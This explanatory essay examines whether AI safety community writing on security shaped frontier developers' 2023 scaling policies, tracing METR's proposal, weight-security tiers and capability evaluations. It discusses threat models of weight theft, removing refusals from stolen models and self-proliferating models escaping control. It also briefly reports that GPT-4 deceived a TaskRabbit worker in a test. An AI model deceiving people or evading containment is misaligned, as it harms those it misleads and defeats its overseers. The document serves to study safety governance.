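# Whether community security warnings shaped the 2023 scaling policies of frontier AI developers

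## What is the question, and what evidence could settle it?

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a policy that commits it to guarding its models more closely as they become more capable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a comparable framework that December. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general AI models of their time. For about four years before these policies appeared, a loose network of people worried about the long-run dangers of AI had been warning that such companies could not protect their models from theft. The policies look like a response to those warnings, but they may equally have come from the companies' own security staff, from governments, or from practices common to all technology firms.

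### What a thief would take

A language model is a network of simple units, with a number on each connection between them. Training adjusts these numbers until the network predicts text well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They fit in a single file, which was about a terabyte for Anthropic's Claude in 2023. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time on "protecting that one file".

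Stealing a model is cheap compared with making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) estimates that this costs less than 1% of the original training cost. A copied file also can't be recalled, so when the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, the leak was irreversible.

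Some people in the industry doubt that stolen weights would lead to catastrophe. Yoav Shoham, co-founder of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, said in VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* that weights are not necessarily what enables bad actors. But explaining the policies depends on knowing who believed in the danger and when they came to believe it.

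RAND's researchers defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop, and people still use that scale. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that both companies were at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not governments.

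### What a scaling policy does

In the AI industry, "scaling" means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. A scaling policy is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to how capable its models become. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) states the idea as a rule: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays its work if they are not. Capability X is the capability threshold, and his example is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

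The "then" half includes two kinds of safeguards. Some govern how people may use a model. Others, which Anthropic calls containment measures, address the risks of merely possessing it, mainly theft of the weights. Anthropic groups both kinds into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 as the next step. OpenAI instead grades capabilities from "low" to "critical" and requires protection of the weights from "high" upwards. Under either scheme, a security tier is the level of protection for weights that a company must reach once its model crosses a threshold.

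Two companies had scaling policies in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with one, more than double the number a year earlier.

### Four places the idea could have come from

The warnings came from an overlapping network of AI safety and effective altruism writers, funders, researchers and organisations (here called "the community"). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do it. Between 2019 and 2023, people in the community published posts and interviews ("the security essays") that urged more work on information security at AI developers.

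The community and the companies overlap. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the field produces and spreads its ideas, describes members dispersed through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. VentureBeat reported that Clinton and two researchers who worked on RAND's study of model weights have close ties to effective altruism, and that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, has longstanding ties to the movement. Until the end of 2023, Matheny also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults before changing its scaling policy. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote down the if-then formula, co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and is married to Anthropic's president.

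The community's essays and people are one candidate source. Company security staff are another. Clinton had spent eleven years at Google before he joined Anthropic, and would hardly have needed a forum post to learn that valuable files need protection. Governments are a third. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, told VentureBeat that many American officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. The last candidate is ordinary industry practice, since firms protect what they paid a lot to make. AI21 kept its weights as a trade secret, and its co-founder does not belong to the effective altruism movement.

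These candidate explanations overlap. Clinton is both a company security chief and a person with community ties, so if he shaped Anthropic's tiers, two of the explanations are true. In a 2019 addendum to his guide to tracing causes, *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier endorses Sherry Zaks's correction that rival explanations can also coincide, or one can contain another. Political scientists had mostly treated them as competitors, only one of which could be right. The candidates may well share the credit, in different proportions for different parts of a policy.

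### Four things to explain

"The policy" is too big a thing to have a single cause, so it helps to take it apart.

1. The capability link is the rule that a model with a stated ability needs a stated level of security, and that the company pauses if it cannot provide it.
2. The attacker ranking is the practice of defining each tier by whom it should stop. For Anthropic, ASL-2 means defence against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 means that non-state groups are unlikely to succeed and that even states would have to spend heavily.
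3. The measures are the actual controls: restricted access to weights, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, security training, compartmentalisation (limiting each employee's access to the secrets that the job requires), and many more.
4. The decision to publish needs its own explanation, because a company could do everything above without telling anyone.

The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures to protect weights in eleven of them but capability thresholds in only nine. The developer Cohere, for instance, has the measures without the thresholds. An explanation of why companies adopted security measures may therefore not explain why they adopted thresholds for changing those measures.

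### How strong is each kind of evidence?

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the essays, and two policies are too few for statistical analysis. Political scientists often face this problem, and one method they use is process tracing, which closely examines evidence from within a single case to see which explanation it supports. Collier sorts such evidence by what we can conclude when an explanation passes or fails a test.

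Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing one does little to prove it. For example, if Anthropic settled its ASL-3 security standard before anyone wrote the security essays, the essays could not have caused the standard.

A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Passing it nearly proves the explanation, but failing it doesn't rule the explanation out, because a guilty person may have hidden the gun before anyone saw it. An example would be an email in which the person drafting a policy pastes in a paragraph from an essay and proposes adopting it. Most evidence is weaker than either kind. Collier calls it "straw in the wind" evidence, which shifts the odds slightly, although several pieces pointing the same way can add up.

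Explicit acknowledgement is the strongest evidence of influence in the public documents. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, now called METR, for advice on its commitments, and wrote that it had developed its security measures in consultation with the team preparing a forthcoming RAND report. A company has little reason to invent such help, but companies tend to thank people without specifying which ideas they contributed. A missing acknowledgement is only weak evidence that there was no influence, because companies do not usually cite the blog posts their staff have read.

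First-hand testimony can fill some of that gap. Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he worked with METR to define responsible scaling policies and make a public case for them. Because he was there, his account deserves a lot of weight on the origin of the capability link. It deserves somewhat less on how much his work influenced any one company, which he may not have been in a position to see. He also discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

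Shared wording is harder to interpret. In its policy, Anthropic promises to limit access to weights to "those whose job function requires it", and Meta has made a promise in the same words. Both were repeating the White House commitments, the voluntary pledges that leading AI companies made to the US government in July 2023, but someone comparing only those two texts might conclude that one company had copied the other. Two texts that share a source will resemble each other whether or not either writer saw the other's work, and the same is true of an essay and a policy that both draw on standard security advice.

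The RAND study shows how hard it can be to separate the sources. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government national security personnel. It thanks Karnofsky, Clinton, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger, among many others, in the acknowledgements. All four candidate sources therefore contributed to the study. If a company's policy matches the RAND report, the company may have learned from RAND, RAND may have learned from the company, or both may have drawn on the same conversations.

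A resemblance between a warning and a later policy is stronger evidence of influence when the shared item is unusual. A rare phrase found in only one earlier text would be good evidence of borrowing. A shared recommendation to restrict access or train staff is almost no evidence, because any competent adviser would give it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five security levels from model weights to research secrets, and describes the measures at the lower levels as matching industry best practice that most frontier developers may already follow.

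Evidence about personnel shows that an idea could have reached a company, not that it did. A person's influence on a policy must also be distinguished from an essay's. If an engineer reads one of the security essays, changes career because of it and later writes part of a company's policy, the essay deserves some of the credit. It deserves none if the engineer already held those views and never read it, or got everything from a previous employer's security manual, even though the resulting policy could be identical word for word.

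Comparing companies can show whether the effect appears where the supposed cause was missing. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst told VentureBeat that he does not think language models pose an existential threat, and that the company protects its weights because losing them would be bad for business. So a developer can guard its weights without sharing the community's fears. This is evidence against the community being a necessary cause of the measures, but it does not bear on the capability link or the attacker ranking.

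The comparison also gets worse with time. After September 2023 any company could read Anthropic's policy and imitate it, so later adopters were no longer independent cases. More recently, California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks, so the decision to publish is also harder to interpret. Andrew Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, recommends using evidence from within a case to guard against the mistakes that come from only comparing cases. That seems right for these policies, and it is a reason to give a company's own account of its drafting more weight than a count of how many others did something similar.

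### The order of events

Timing is the cheapest test to run. A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates work as a hoop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | First of the security essays |
| 2022 | Further security essays |
| During 2023 | ARC Evals and Karnofsky develop the idea of responsible scaling policies |
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's Llama model leak |
| Spring 2023 | Clinton joins Anthropic |
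| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* takes effect |
| Autumn 2023 | RAND's interim report on securing model weights |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* |

The essays of 2019 and 2022 came early enough that they could have influenced both companies' policies, and so did the White House commitments, which came sixty days before Anthropic's policy. The executive order and the summit came too late to have prompted that policy, though officials had already been preparing both and companies may have known about them in advance. Both came before OpenAI's framework, which followed Anthropic's policy by ninety days.

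However, an idea can be available before its publication date. Anthropic credits RAND's work on weights by name because its staff had consulted the researchers before the report was published. The dates in the table alone would suggest that this work came too late to affect Anthropic's policy.

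## What had the community's security essays asked for by September 2023?

Much of what the community wrote about security before September 2023 was career advice. The security essays could have influenced the 2023 policies only through ideas they contained, so they could explain at most a fairly small part of those policies.

### A call for recruits

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) for people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs) and were open to changing jobs. Both worked at Open Philanthropy but weren't writing on its behalf.

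Zabel and Muehlhauser argue briefly that as AI improves, states and other attackers will try to steal "AI-related intellectual property" from the leading projects. Successful theft would make it more likely that a malicious or careless group deploys the most powerful AI first. It would also worsen races between developers, leaving less time to make the technology safe. They describe this as a common view among people who had studied the subject for several years. The worry was therefore older than their post, and someone at an AI company could easily have held it in 2023 without having read them.

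Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees in February 2018, and still hadn't found one when the post appeared sixteen months later. Security professionals repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that it was a seller's market. A strong candidate could manage a large team at a big technology company for six or seven figures, while Open Philanthropy was offering unusual work with less prestige in the field. Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore hoped to persuade people who already cared about catastrophic risk to learn security. They estimated that there was demand for roughly 3 to 15 such people at the time, mostly for work on AI, and thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years. Their best guess was that recruits should train on a top security team, for instance at Google or in an intelligence agency.

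The post never asks an AI company to change anything. It lists the kinds of work a security expert would do, such as identifying likely attackers and auditing defences, but doesn't recommend any particular defence. OpenAI staff were among those who commented on the draft, so at least someone there knew the argument four years before the company published its framework. One reader gave direct testimony that the post had affected their career, commenting that it had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the next Tuesday.

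### From competition to extinction, in six steps

A full argument about AI developers' security came three years later, in May 2022. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, of the research organisation GovAI, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They presented it as a follow-up to the 2019 post, and Muehlhauser gave them feedback on it.

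1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, is among the technologies most likely to cause human extinction. Whoever develops it needs to be extremely cautious.
2. Developers will compete hard to build it, and states will want it too, for military and economic advantage.
3. States will therefore try to hack the developers, along with the companies that supply their chips and software.
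4. AI systems are so complex that keeping a capable state out is extremely difficult, and current defences are inadequate.
5. If developers could keep attackers out, incautious groups would find it harder to build AGI, and the developers themselves would feel less competitive pressure. Both effects reduce the risk of extinction.
6. Developers should therefore make an extraordinary effort on security, and start early, because security is hard to add later.

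Most of the evidence is for steps 3 and 4. Chinese hackers had targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stolen designs. The paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The core of the Linux operating system alone contains over 20 million lines of code that attackers can search for flaws. Ladish and Heim also showed how widely attacks vary in difficulty. Pegasus, a tool that cost governments millions of dollars, could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. But the people who hijacked the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates in 2020 were probably teenagers, who manipulated a few employees into giving up their credentials.

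Step 2 depends on what governments believe. Ladish and Heim acknowledged that a state that doesn't see AGI as strategically important has less reason to steal it, whatever its real importance. But they expected states to become interested, partly because militaries and intelligence agencies can read the same arguments that convinced effective altruists.

Step 5 is less developed, because the essays don't explain why better security would ease competition. Presumably a company can slow down if it trusts its lead to last. But a rival can also catch up through its own research, which better security doesn't prevent.

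Ladish and Heim end their essay by urging the AI alignment and governance community to take security seriously. They also want AI developers to prioritise it, and say that companies this important should have security on a par with national governments. They recommend up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption, strong multi-factor authentication, staff training and background checks. This is standard advice, and they say they care more about awareness and investment than about any specific control. They mention attackers stealing models, source code and intellectual property, but don't single out model weights.

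### Would it matter, and could anyone do it?

Some readers doubted that theft was an important problem. One argued that very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another asked what secrets were worth keeping, since most AI research was public and people had already built open-source counterparts to GPT-3 and to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The reply was that norms were slowly changing, and that OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the weights of GPT-2 had been a big step.

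This is a good objection to guarding research ideas but a much weaker one to guarding weights. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training a model, which someone who has only read a paper about it would still have to pay. Ladish and Heim had invited the objection by treating everything a developer might lose as one kind of asset. The sceptic about espionage later added that misaligned AIs obviously shouldn't leak, which concedes much of the point.

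Another reader expected companies to insure themselves against theft, since film studios and software firms also put hundreds of millions of dollars into files that are easy to copy. Someone answered that insurance might cover a company's financial loss but nobody would sell a policy against human extinction. This gap in what insurance covers is the main reason to think that commercial caution and the community's fears might lead to different levels of security.

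More of the objections were about feasibility. One reader thought that AI labs could keep out most attackers but not the best-resourced states, which can recruit insiders or tamper with suppliers, and that protection against those states would have to come from treaties or mutual deterrence. Another asked whether even the technology giants could withstand a motivated great power. The answer in the thread was that an ordinary company couldn't, but one making an extraordinary effort might, and it was worth finding out. Many plans for making AI safe also fail if nobody can secure AGI development.

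A security-minded commenter on LessWrong, a related forum, wrote that to succeed, the company would have to design and manufacture its own hardware, run mathematically verified software, and require every change to its systems to be approved by more people than could plausibly be spies. The commenter doubted that this was achievable and worried that the cost would slow careful developers down while careless ones got ahead. Ladish (2024) made a similar argument in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessing that protection against the top states would take about a third of an AI company's budget and saying that companies that paid for it would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't.

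One reader saw some benefit in espionage. A government whose spies report that its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety, and spying can help check whether others are keeping a treaty. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm.

### Practical advice from inside Anthropic

The most detailed advice about protecting a model came in a podcast interview with Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the community, released the interview in June 2022 but had recorded it on 31 March, before Ladish and Heim's essay appeared. DasSarma was already describing the weights as the thing to protect. She said a file of a couple of gigabytes could cost millions of dollars to produce, which made it an appealing target.

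She sorted attackers into individuals (including a company's own employees), criminals and states, but did not say which defences should stop which group. Her recommendations were much more specific:

- limit who has direct access to the weights, and run background checks on staff;
- watch for odd behaviour, such as someone opening files from Omaha when every employee is in San Francisco;
- encrypt saved copies of a model that nobody is using, and move them to storage that takes hours to restore and sets off an alarm when someone tries;
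- give staff laptops that the company controls;
- check people's identity at every step instead of trusting anyone who is on the office network.

All of this slows work down, and she repeated a saying in her field that the most secure system is the one you never turn on.

The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether developers should avoid training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing such models was a reason not to train them, and said that many labs were thinking about this. But she thought it was important to develop defences, because people find capable models alluring and tend to build them anyway. She was worried about the present state of those defences, saying that "if we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen".

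The interview is weak evidence of community influence because an Anthropic employee was explaining her own work to the community's audience. A match between her recommendations and Anthropic's later policy would be better evidence of what Anthropic's staff thought than of the effect of outside warnings. She mostly wanted listeners to apply for jobs. Anthropic was looking for security, infrastructure and data engineers, and she thought it could easily take on four or five more people doing work like hers.

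### Karnofsky turns to the companies

Holden Karnofsky wrote most directly about what AI companies should do. In an analysis of the "deployment problem", meaning what a developer should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a company called Magma. He wanted Magma to prioritise internal security, both to prevent its AI systems from exploiting security flaws and to prevent the theft of critical information, "especially its AI systems' weights".

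That December, Karnofsky (2022) argued more simply in *Racing through a minefield* that whoever steals a model's weights may be much less cautious than its builder. He added that a commercial project usually needs reasonable security against hackers but doesn't necessarily need to resist a well-resourced state. If he was right, ordinary business incentives could explain the lower security tiers in the 2023 policies but would be a weaker explanation for the higher ones.

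Two months later, in *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) urged people who worked at the companies to go beyond the security that normal commercial incentives would call for. He wrote that secure enough systems could take years to build, so companies might need to hire people to experiment with exotic arrangements as well as people to handle everyday needs. He also suggested that companies draft safety standards, and offered a template: an AI system is dangerous if it can do *blank*, and if we observe this we will take "safety and security measures such as" *blank*.

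Karnofsky's post on his blog, Cold Takes, linked security measures to model capabilities seven months before Anthropic's policy took effect, but it didn't specify the capabilities or the measures. Elsewhere in the post, he listed questions for companies to discuss ahead of time, including under what circumstances they would stop training more powerful models and at what point extremely costly security measures would be worth using. He asked these two questions separately, whereas Anthropic's policy connects them.

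He also recommended that companies state, publicly or internally, how they would handle such decisions, although he thought these commitments should generally be non-binding.

It is unclear how much of this was news to the companies. Karnofsky wrote that he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at each thing he discussed, but he chose not to name them. Some developers were evidently already working on these things in February 2023, so he may have been passing on their ideas as well as offering his own.

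Karnofsky spoke about security again later that year, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, a later 80,000 Hours compilation, he argued that every good future relies on strong information security and described how hard it had been to hire security experts. Open Philanthropy staff had made the same complaint about hiring in 2019.

### Checking the essays against the policies

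The table shows which of five features of Anthropic's 2023 policy appear in each main text. "Partly" means that the text includes the idea but states it too loosely for a company to adopt as a rule.

| Text | Weights named as the asset | Attackers ranked by strength | Concrete measures | Security required before a capability | Pause if security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No |
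| Ladish and Heim, 2022 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| 80,000 Hours interview with DasSarma, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Only as the host's question |
| Karnofsky, *Racing through a minefield*, 2022 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Karnofsky, *What AI companies can do today to help*, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

The clearest omission from all five texts is a request that developers stop if their security is too weak. *Racing through a minefield* includes a commitment not to build or deploy a system that fails a test for danger, but that concerns what the model might do, however well the company guards it. Anthropic must have got its rule about pausing for weak security from somewhere else, or from things the same people said in conversation but not in their essays.

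The attacker ranking is also mostly missing from the essays. Ladish and Heim thought that stopping ordinary cybercriminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, and that stopping states was extremely difficult. Karnofsky made the same distinction between hackers and states. These essays distinguish two kinds of attacker but don't set out a series of tiers. Ladish and Heim wanted security comparable to a national government's and described no step short of that, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 is an intermediate stage. Ladish did use five levels of security in a talk in February 2024, when Anthropic's policy was already five months old. He may well have got the levels from RAND, whose interim report he praised in the talk as the most exciting thing he had seen the previous year.

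The remaining elements are the link between capabilities and security, which only Karnofsky had sketched, and the importance of protecting weights, which he and DasSarma had both stated plainly. A company that read all five texts in the summer of 2023 would have learned that it should write a rule connecting dangerous capabilities to security, but it would still have had to decide which capabilities to cover, how much security to require and what to do if it failed.

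The requests also lean towards recruitment. Excluding Karnofsky's 2023 interview, which covered many other subjects, there are seven pieces. Three mainly asked for people to enter the field: the 2019 post, the DasSarma interview and 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), which referred readers to the 2019 post and suggested that anyone unsuited to the work share the idea with a friend. Three others, all by Karnofsky, asked for changes in what companies do. Ladish and Heim asked for both, since they wanted developers to invest in security and promised a sequel about how to enter the field.

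The case that the essays directly influenced company policy therefore rests heavily on one author, who in 2023 was also working on the policy idea itself, so it is hard to separate the influence of his posts from his influence in person. The career advice could have worked more slowly, by changing who helped write a company's policy. In his 2024 talk, Ladish reported that many more people were approaching him and 80,000 Hours about security work than two years earlier. Some of them may have later drafted a security tier, even though no essay had described one.

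## Who proposed tying security to a model's capabilities?

The security essays contained almost nothing about tying a company's security to what its models can do. METR published the fullest early statement of that idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. METR was then called ARC Evals and was the model-testing team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano.

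### What METR proposed

METR thought a good responsible scaling policy needed five parts:

1. Limits: which observations about a model's capabilities would mean that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be.
2. Protections: which safeguards the developer is relying on to contain catastrophic risks.
3. Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
4. Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and the safeguards can't quickly catch up.
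5. Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its word, and how it will avoid changing the policy hastily or in secret.

Suppose a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need restrictions that reliably stopped every user, including employees, from getting this help, and security strong enough that nobody could steal the weights and so escape the restrictions. A developer without adequate restrictions could leave the model unused, but this would not make up for weak security, because the weights would already exist and could be stolen. METR advised developers with weak security to protect the weights as well as possible and build no more models of this kind until their security was strong enough.

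METR asked for a pause when security is too weak, which none of the five main security essays had done. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, after Anthropic's policy had come out, that if a company has said it will secure the weights and finds that it can't, it pauses until it can. He wanted security to come early because weak security undermines the other safeguards. He also expected security failures to play a central part in many of the catastrophes that might happen within a couple of years.

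METR's other example was a model that can acquire money and computing power, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Such a model might escape on its own, whereas most of the security essays were about theft by people. Until society could shut such models down, METR wanted developers to keep them in extremely secure settings, stop further development while they worked on the risk, or both.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a company announcing a pause because its model can help with cyberattacks would be telling China which weights to steal. Christiano replied that the company needn't announce what it has built. It can publish the capabilities it is prepared to handle, and raise its protections before its models reach that limit. This is a good answer if the company's security is ahead of its models, but less good if its security has fallen behind, because then the company has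 to pause.

### From proposal to procedure

Anthropic turned the idea into a testing schedule, promising to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods), and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

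If a model triggers a test and the next level's containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they aren't ready, it pauses training and checks whether the test was too cautious. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights and convenes a group including its chief executive and head of security to decide whether the danger merits deleting the weights.

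Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and METR were developing and of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. In its announcement of the policy, the company also recognised METR's "leadership in originating and spearheading" the framework. This acknowledgement is much stronger evidence than most because Anthropic named a particular idea and said whose it was.

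Anthropic published before METR, but it evidently got the idea through direct contact with METR, before there was a public text. Anthropic described METR's framework as still in development, and METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties.

### A conversation in late 2022

Anthropic's leaders later described an earlier origin for the idea, partly inside the company. In *Building Anthropic*, a December 2024 conversation among the company's co-founders, one speaker, almost certainly chief executive Dario Amodei, says that he and Christiano first talked about the idea in late 2022. In the same conversation, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic leadership conversation*, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, names "Dario and Paul" first among the people behind the policy's big ideas.

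By his account, they first asked whether to cap scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed strange because the company would impose it and then lift it, so they moved on to a series of thresholds, each with tests to run and stricter safety and security measures to adopt. They then decided that a third party should develop the idea, because other companies would be less likely to adopt something from a competitor. Christiano designed it, changing many features, while Anthropic worked on its own version through many drafts.

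Amodei remembered Christiano announcing the concept first and Anthropic following within a month or two, but METR published its post a week after Anthropic published its policy. He may have been thinking of an earlier private announcement. But he was recalling events from fifteen months before, and could have misremembered other details too.

Anthropic's two accounts also served different purposes. If the company believed that rivals would resist an idea from a competitor, it had a reason in 2023 to give METR all the credit. By the end of 2024, several other developers had announced or published similar policies, so Anthropic's founders could claim some of the credit without discouraging others from adopting them. It is hard to know which account is less reliable.

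Christiano is central to both accounts and to METR's. METR credited him with "much of the intellectual content and design" of responsible scaling policies, so his leading role seems about as well established as anything in this story. Amodei's part in the first conversation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is his own memory.

Christiano, who designed the framework as a third party, also had a formal role at Anthropic, the first company to adopt it. He was one of the five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust when its policy took effect.

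### Tests came before policies

A rule with capability thresholds is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed one. People in the community had been working on that problem since 2022. In the comments on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a former colleague of Beth Barnes and Jade Leung gave them most of the credit for the idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The colleague remembered the testing starting at all three leading companies in the summer of 2022. Another commenter remembered Leung helping to propose it that April and Barnes starting what became METR in June. The commenters couldn't settle whether Anthropic had thought of it separately. Their recollections are poor evidence about who was first, but they suggest that the testing work began before Amodei's conversation with Christiano.

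Barnes, who led METR, had become involved in effective altruism around 2014. She explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that she wanted someone to check whether very dangerous AI systems were safe before anyone built them, and certainly before anyone gave them access to the internet. Her team concentrated on models that might try to seize power on their own. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the team tested whether the models could spread by themselves. In one test, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

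In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Barnes (2023) said her team was developing standards for scaling or deploying models "conditional on the results" of safety evaluations. A podcast edition came out in May 2023, nearly four months before Anthropic's policy. The talk already contained most of the idea of tying security to capabilities, which grew out of a worry about what models might do by themselves rather than about theft.

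The same month, a larger group published a similar plan with a place for security in it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They wanted the results of tests to inform decisions about four things:

- whether and how to train a model;
- whether and how to deploy it;
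- what to tell outsiders about it;
- what security to apply to it.

Sufficiently worrying results would be a reason to delay or pause a training run. The lead author and many of the others worked at Google DeepMind, but the 21 authors also included Christiano, Leung (by then at OpenAI) and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" said that models at risk of having dangerous capabilities would need "strong and novel security controls". It said developers should consider insiders, outsiders (including states) and the model itself as possible threats. The suggested controls included mock attacks on the whole infrastructure, tight limits on the model's access to networks, and a rule that two people must authorise any change to the systems that build and run it. Most of these controls are meant to contain a misbehaving model or prevent tampering, and none is specifically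 meant to stop someone from copying the weights.

Shevlane and colleagues also didn't specify how much security each capability requires, or tell developers to stop if their security falls short. Anthropic would have had to get those parts from METR or its own staff. But the paper shows that people at three frontier developers had endorsed the general principle by May 2023. This makes it harder to credit any one person with the idea, and helps explain why companies were receptive when METR brought them a more definite proposal.

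### Levels borrowed from biology

The numbered levels have a different origin. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which are standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Each biosafety level is a set of precautions, and more dangerous organisms require higher levels. Likewise, "ASL-3" strictly refers to a set of safeguards, and an "ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model that needs them. In its post, METR discussed each dangerous capability separately instead of using numbered levels.

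Biosafety is also a precedent for tying security to capabilities, since it already matched precautions to the hazard. Anthropic's staff could have borrowed that principle from laboratories without help from the community. But a laboratory generally knows which organism it has before work begins, while a developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it, so the tests, and the pause when one finds a dangerous capability, had to come from somewhere other than biosafety.

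Anthropic also pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, while the higher AI Safety Levels are for systems that nobody has built. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 and promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

Conventional risk management seems to have contributed less. A critic replying to one of Christiano's posts complained that Anthropic had invented a new framework and ignored established, more comprehensive practices. One critic's opinion is weak evidence, but it suggests that the policy didn't follow industry custom.

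### Karnofsky's part

Holden Karnofsky's February 2023 post for people at AI companies had come close to tying security to a model's capabilities, with a template about dangerous abilities and "safety and security measures". The post is the best candidate for a security essay that directly inspired the rule, but his other writing from that month suggests he was joining work already in progress.

On 23 February, Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would spend about three months working directly on AI safety, starting on 8 March. He would first work on safety standards, meaning documented expectations that companies won't build or deploy systems that systematic tests show to be too risky. He wrote that some companies were already very interested in regulating themselves this way, and that he wanted to help with "the work ARC and others are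 doing". The template in his post may therefore have been an early public sketch of ARC's work. If so, the post and Anthropic's policy are similar because both drew on that work.

Later documents are fairly consistent about what Karnofsky did next. METR thanked him and a colleague, Chris Painter, for "help with framing and language". In *We're not ready*, written while he was still at Open Philanthropy, he said he had spent much of the last few months trying to get responsible scaling policies adopted. When he left for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in April 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* quoted him on his work over roughly the past year, which had covered dangerous capabilities, early warning signs, and protective measures such as strong information security.

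In the 2024 paper where he recalled working with METR, Karnofsky added that he had mostly been encouraging companies in private. He credited the phrase "if-then commitments" to another paper. In February 2026 he wrote that he had worked with METR to "develop and pitch the basic idea". His claim to have helped pitch it is well supported. His claim to have helped develop it goes slightly further than METR's thanks for framing and language, but the two are compatible because the way a proposal is framed can affect what it includes.

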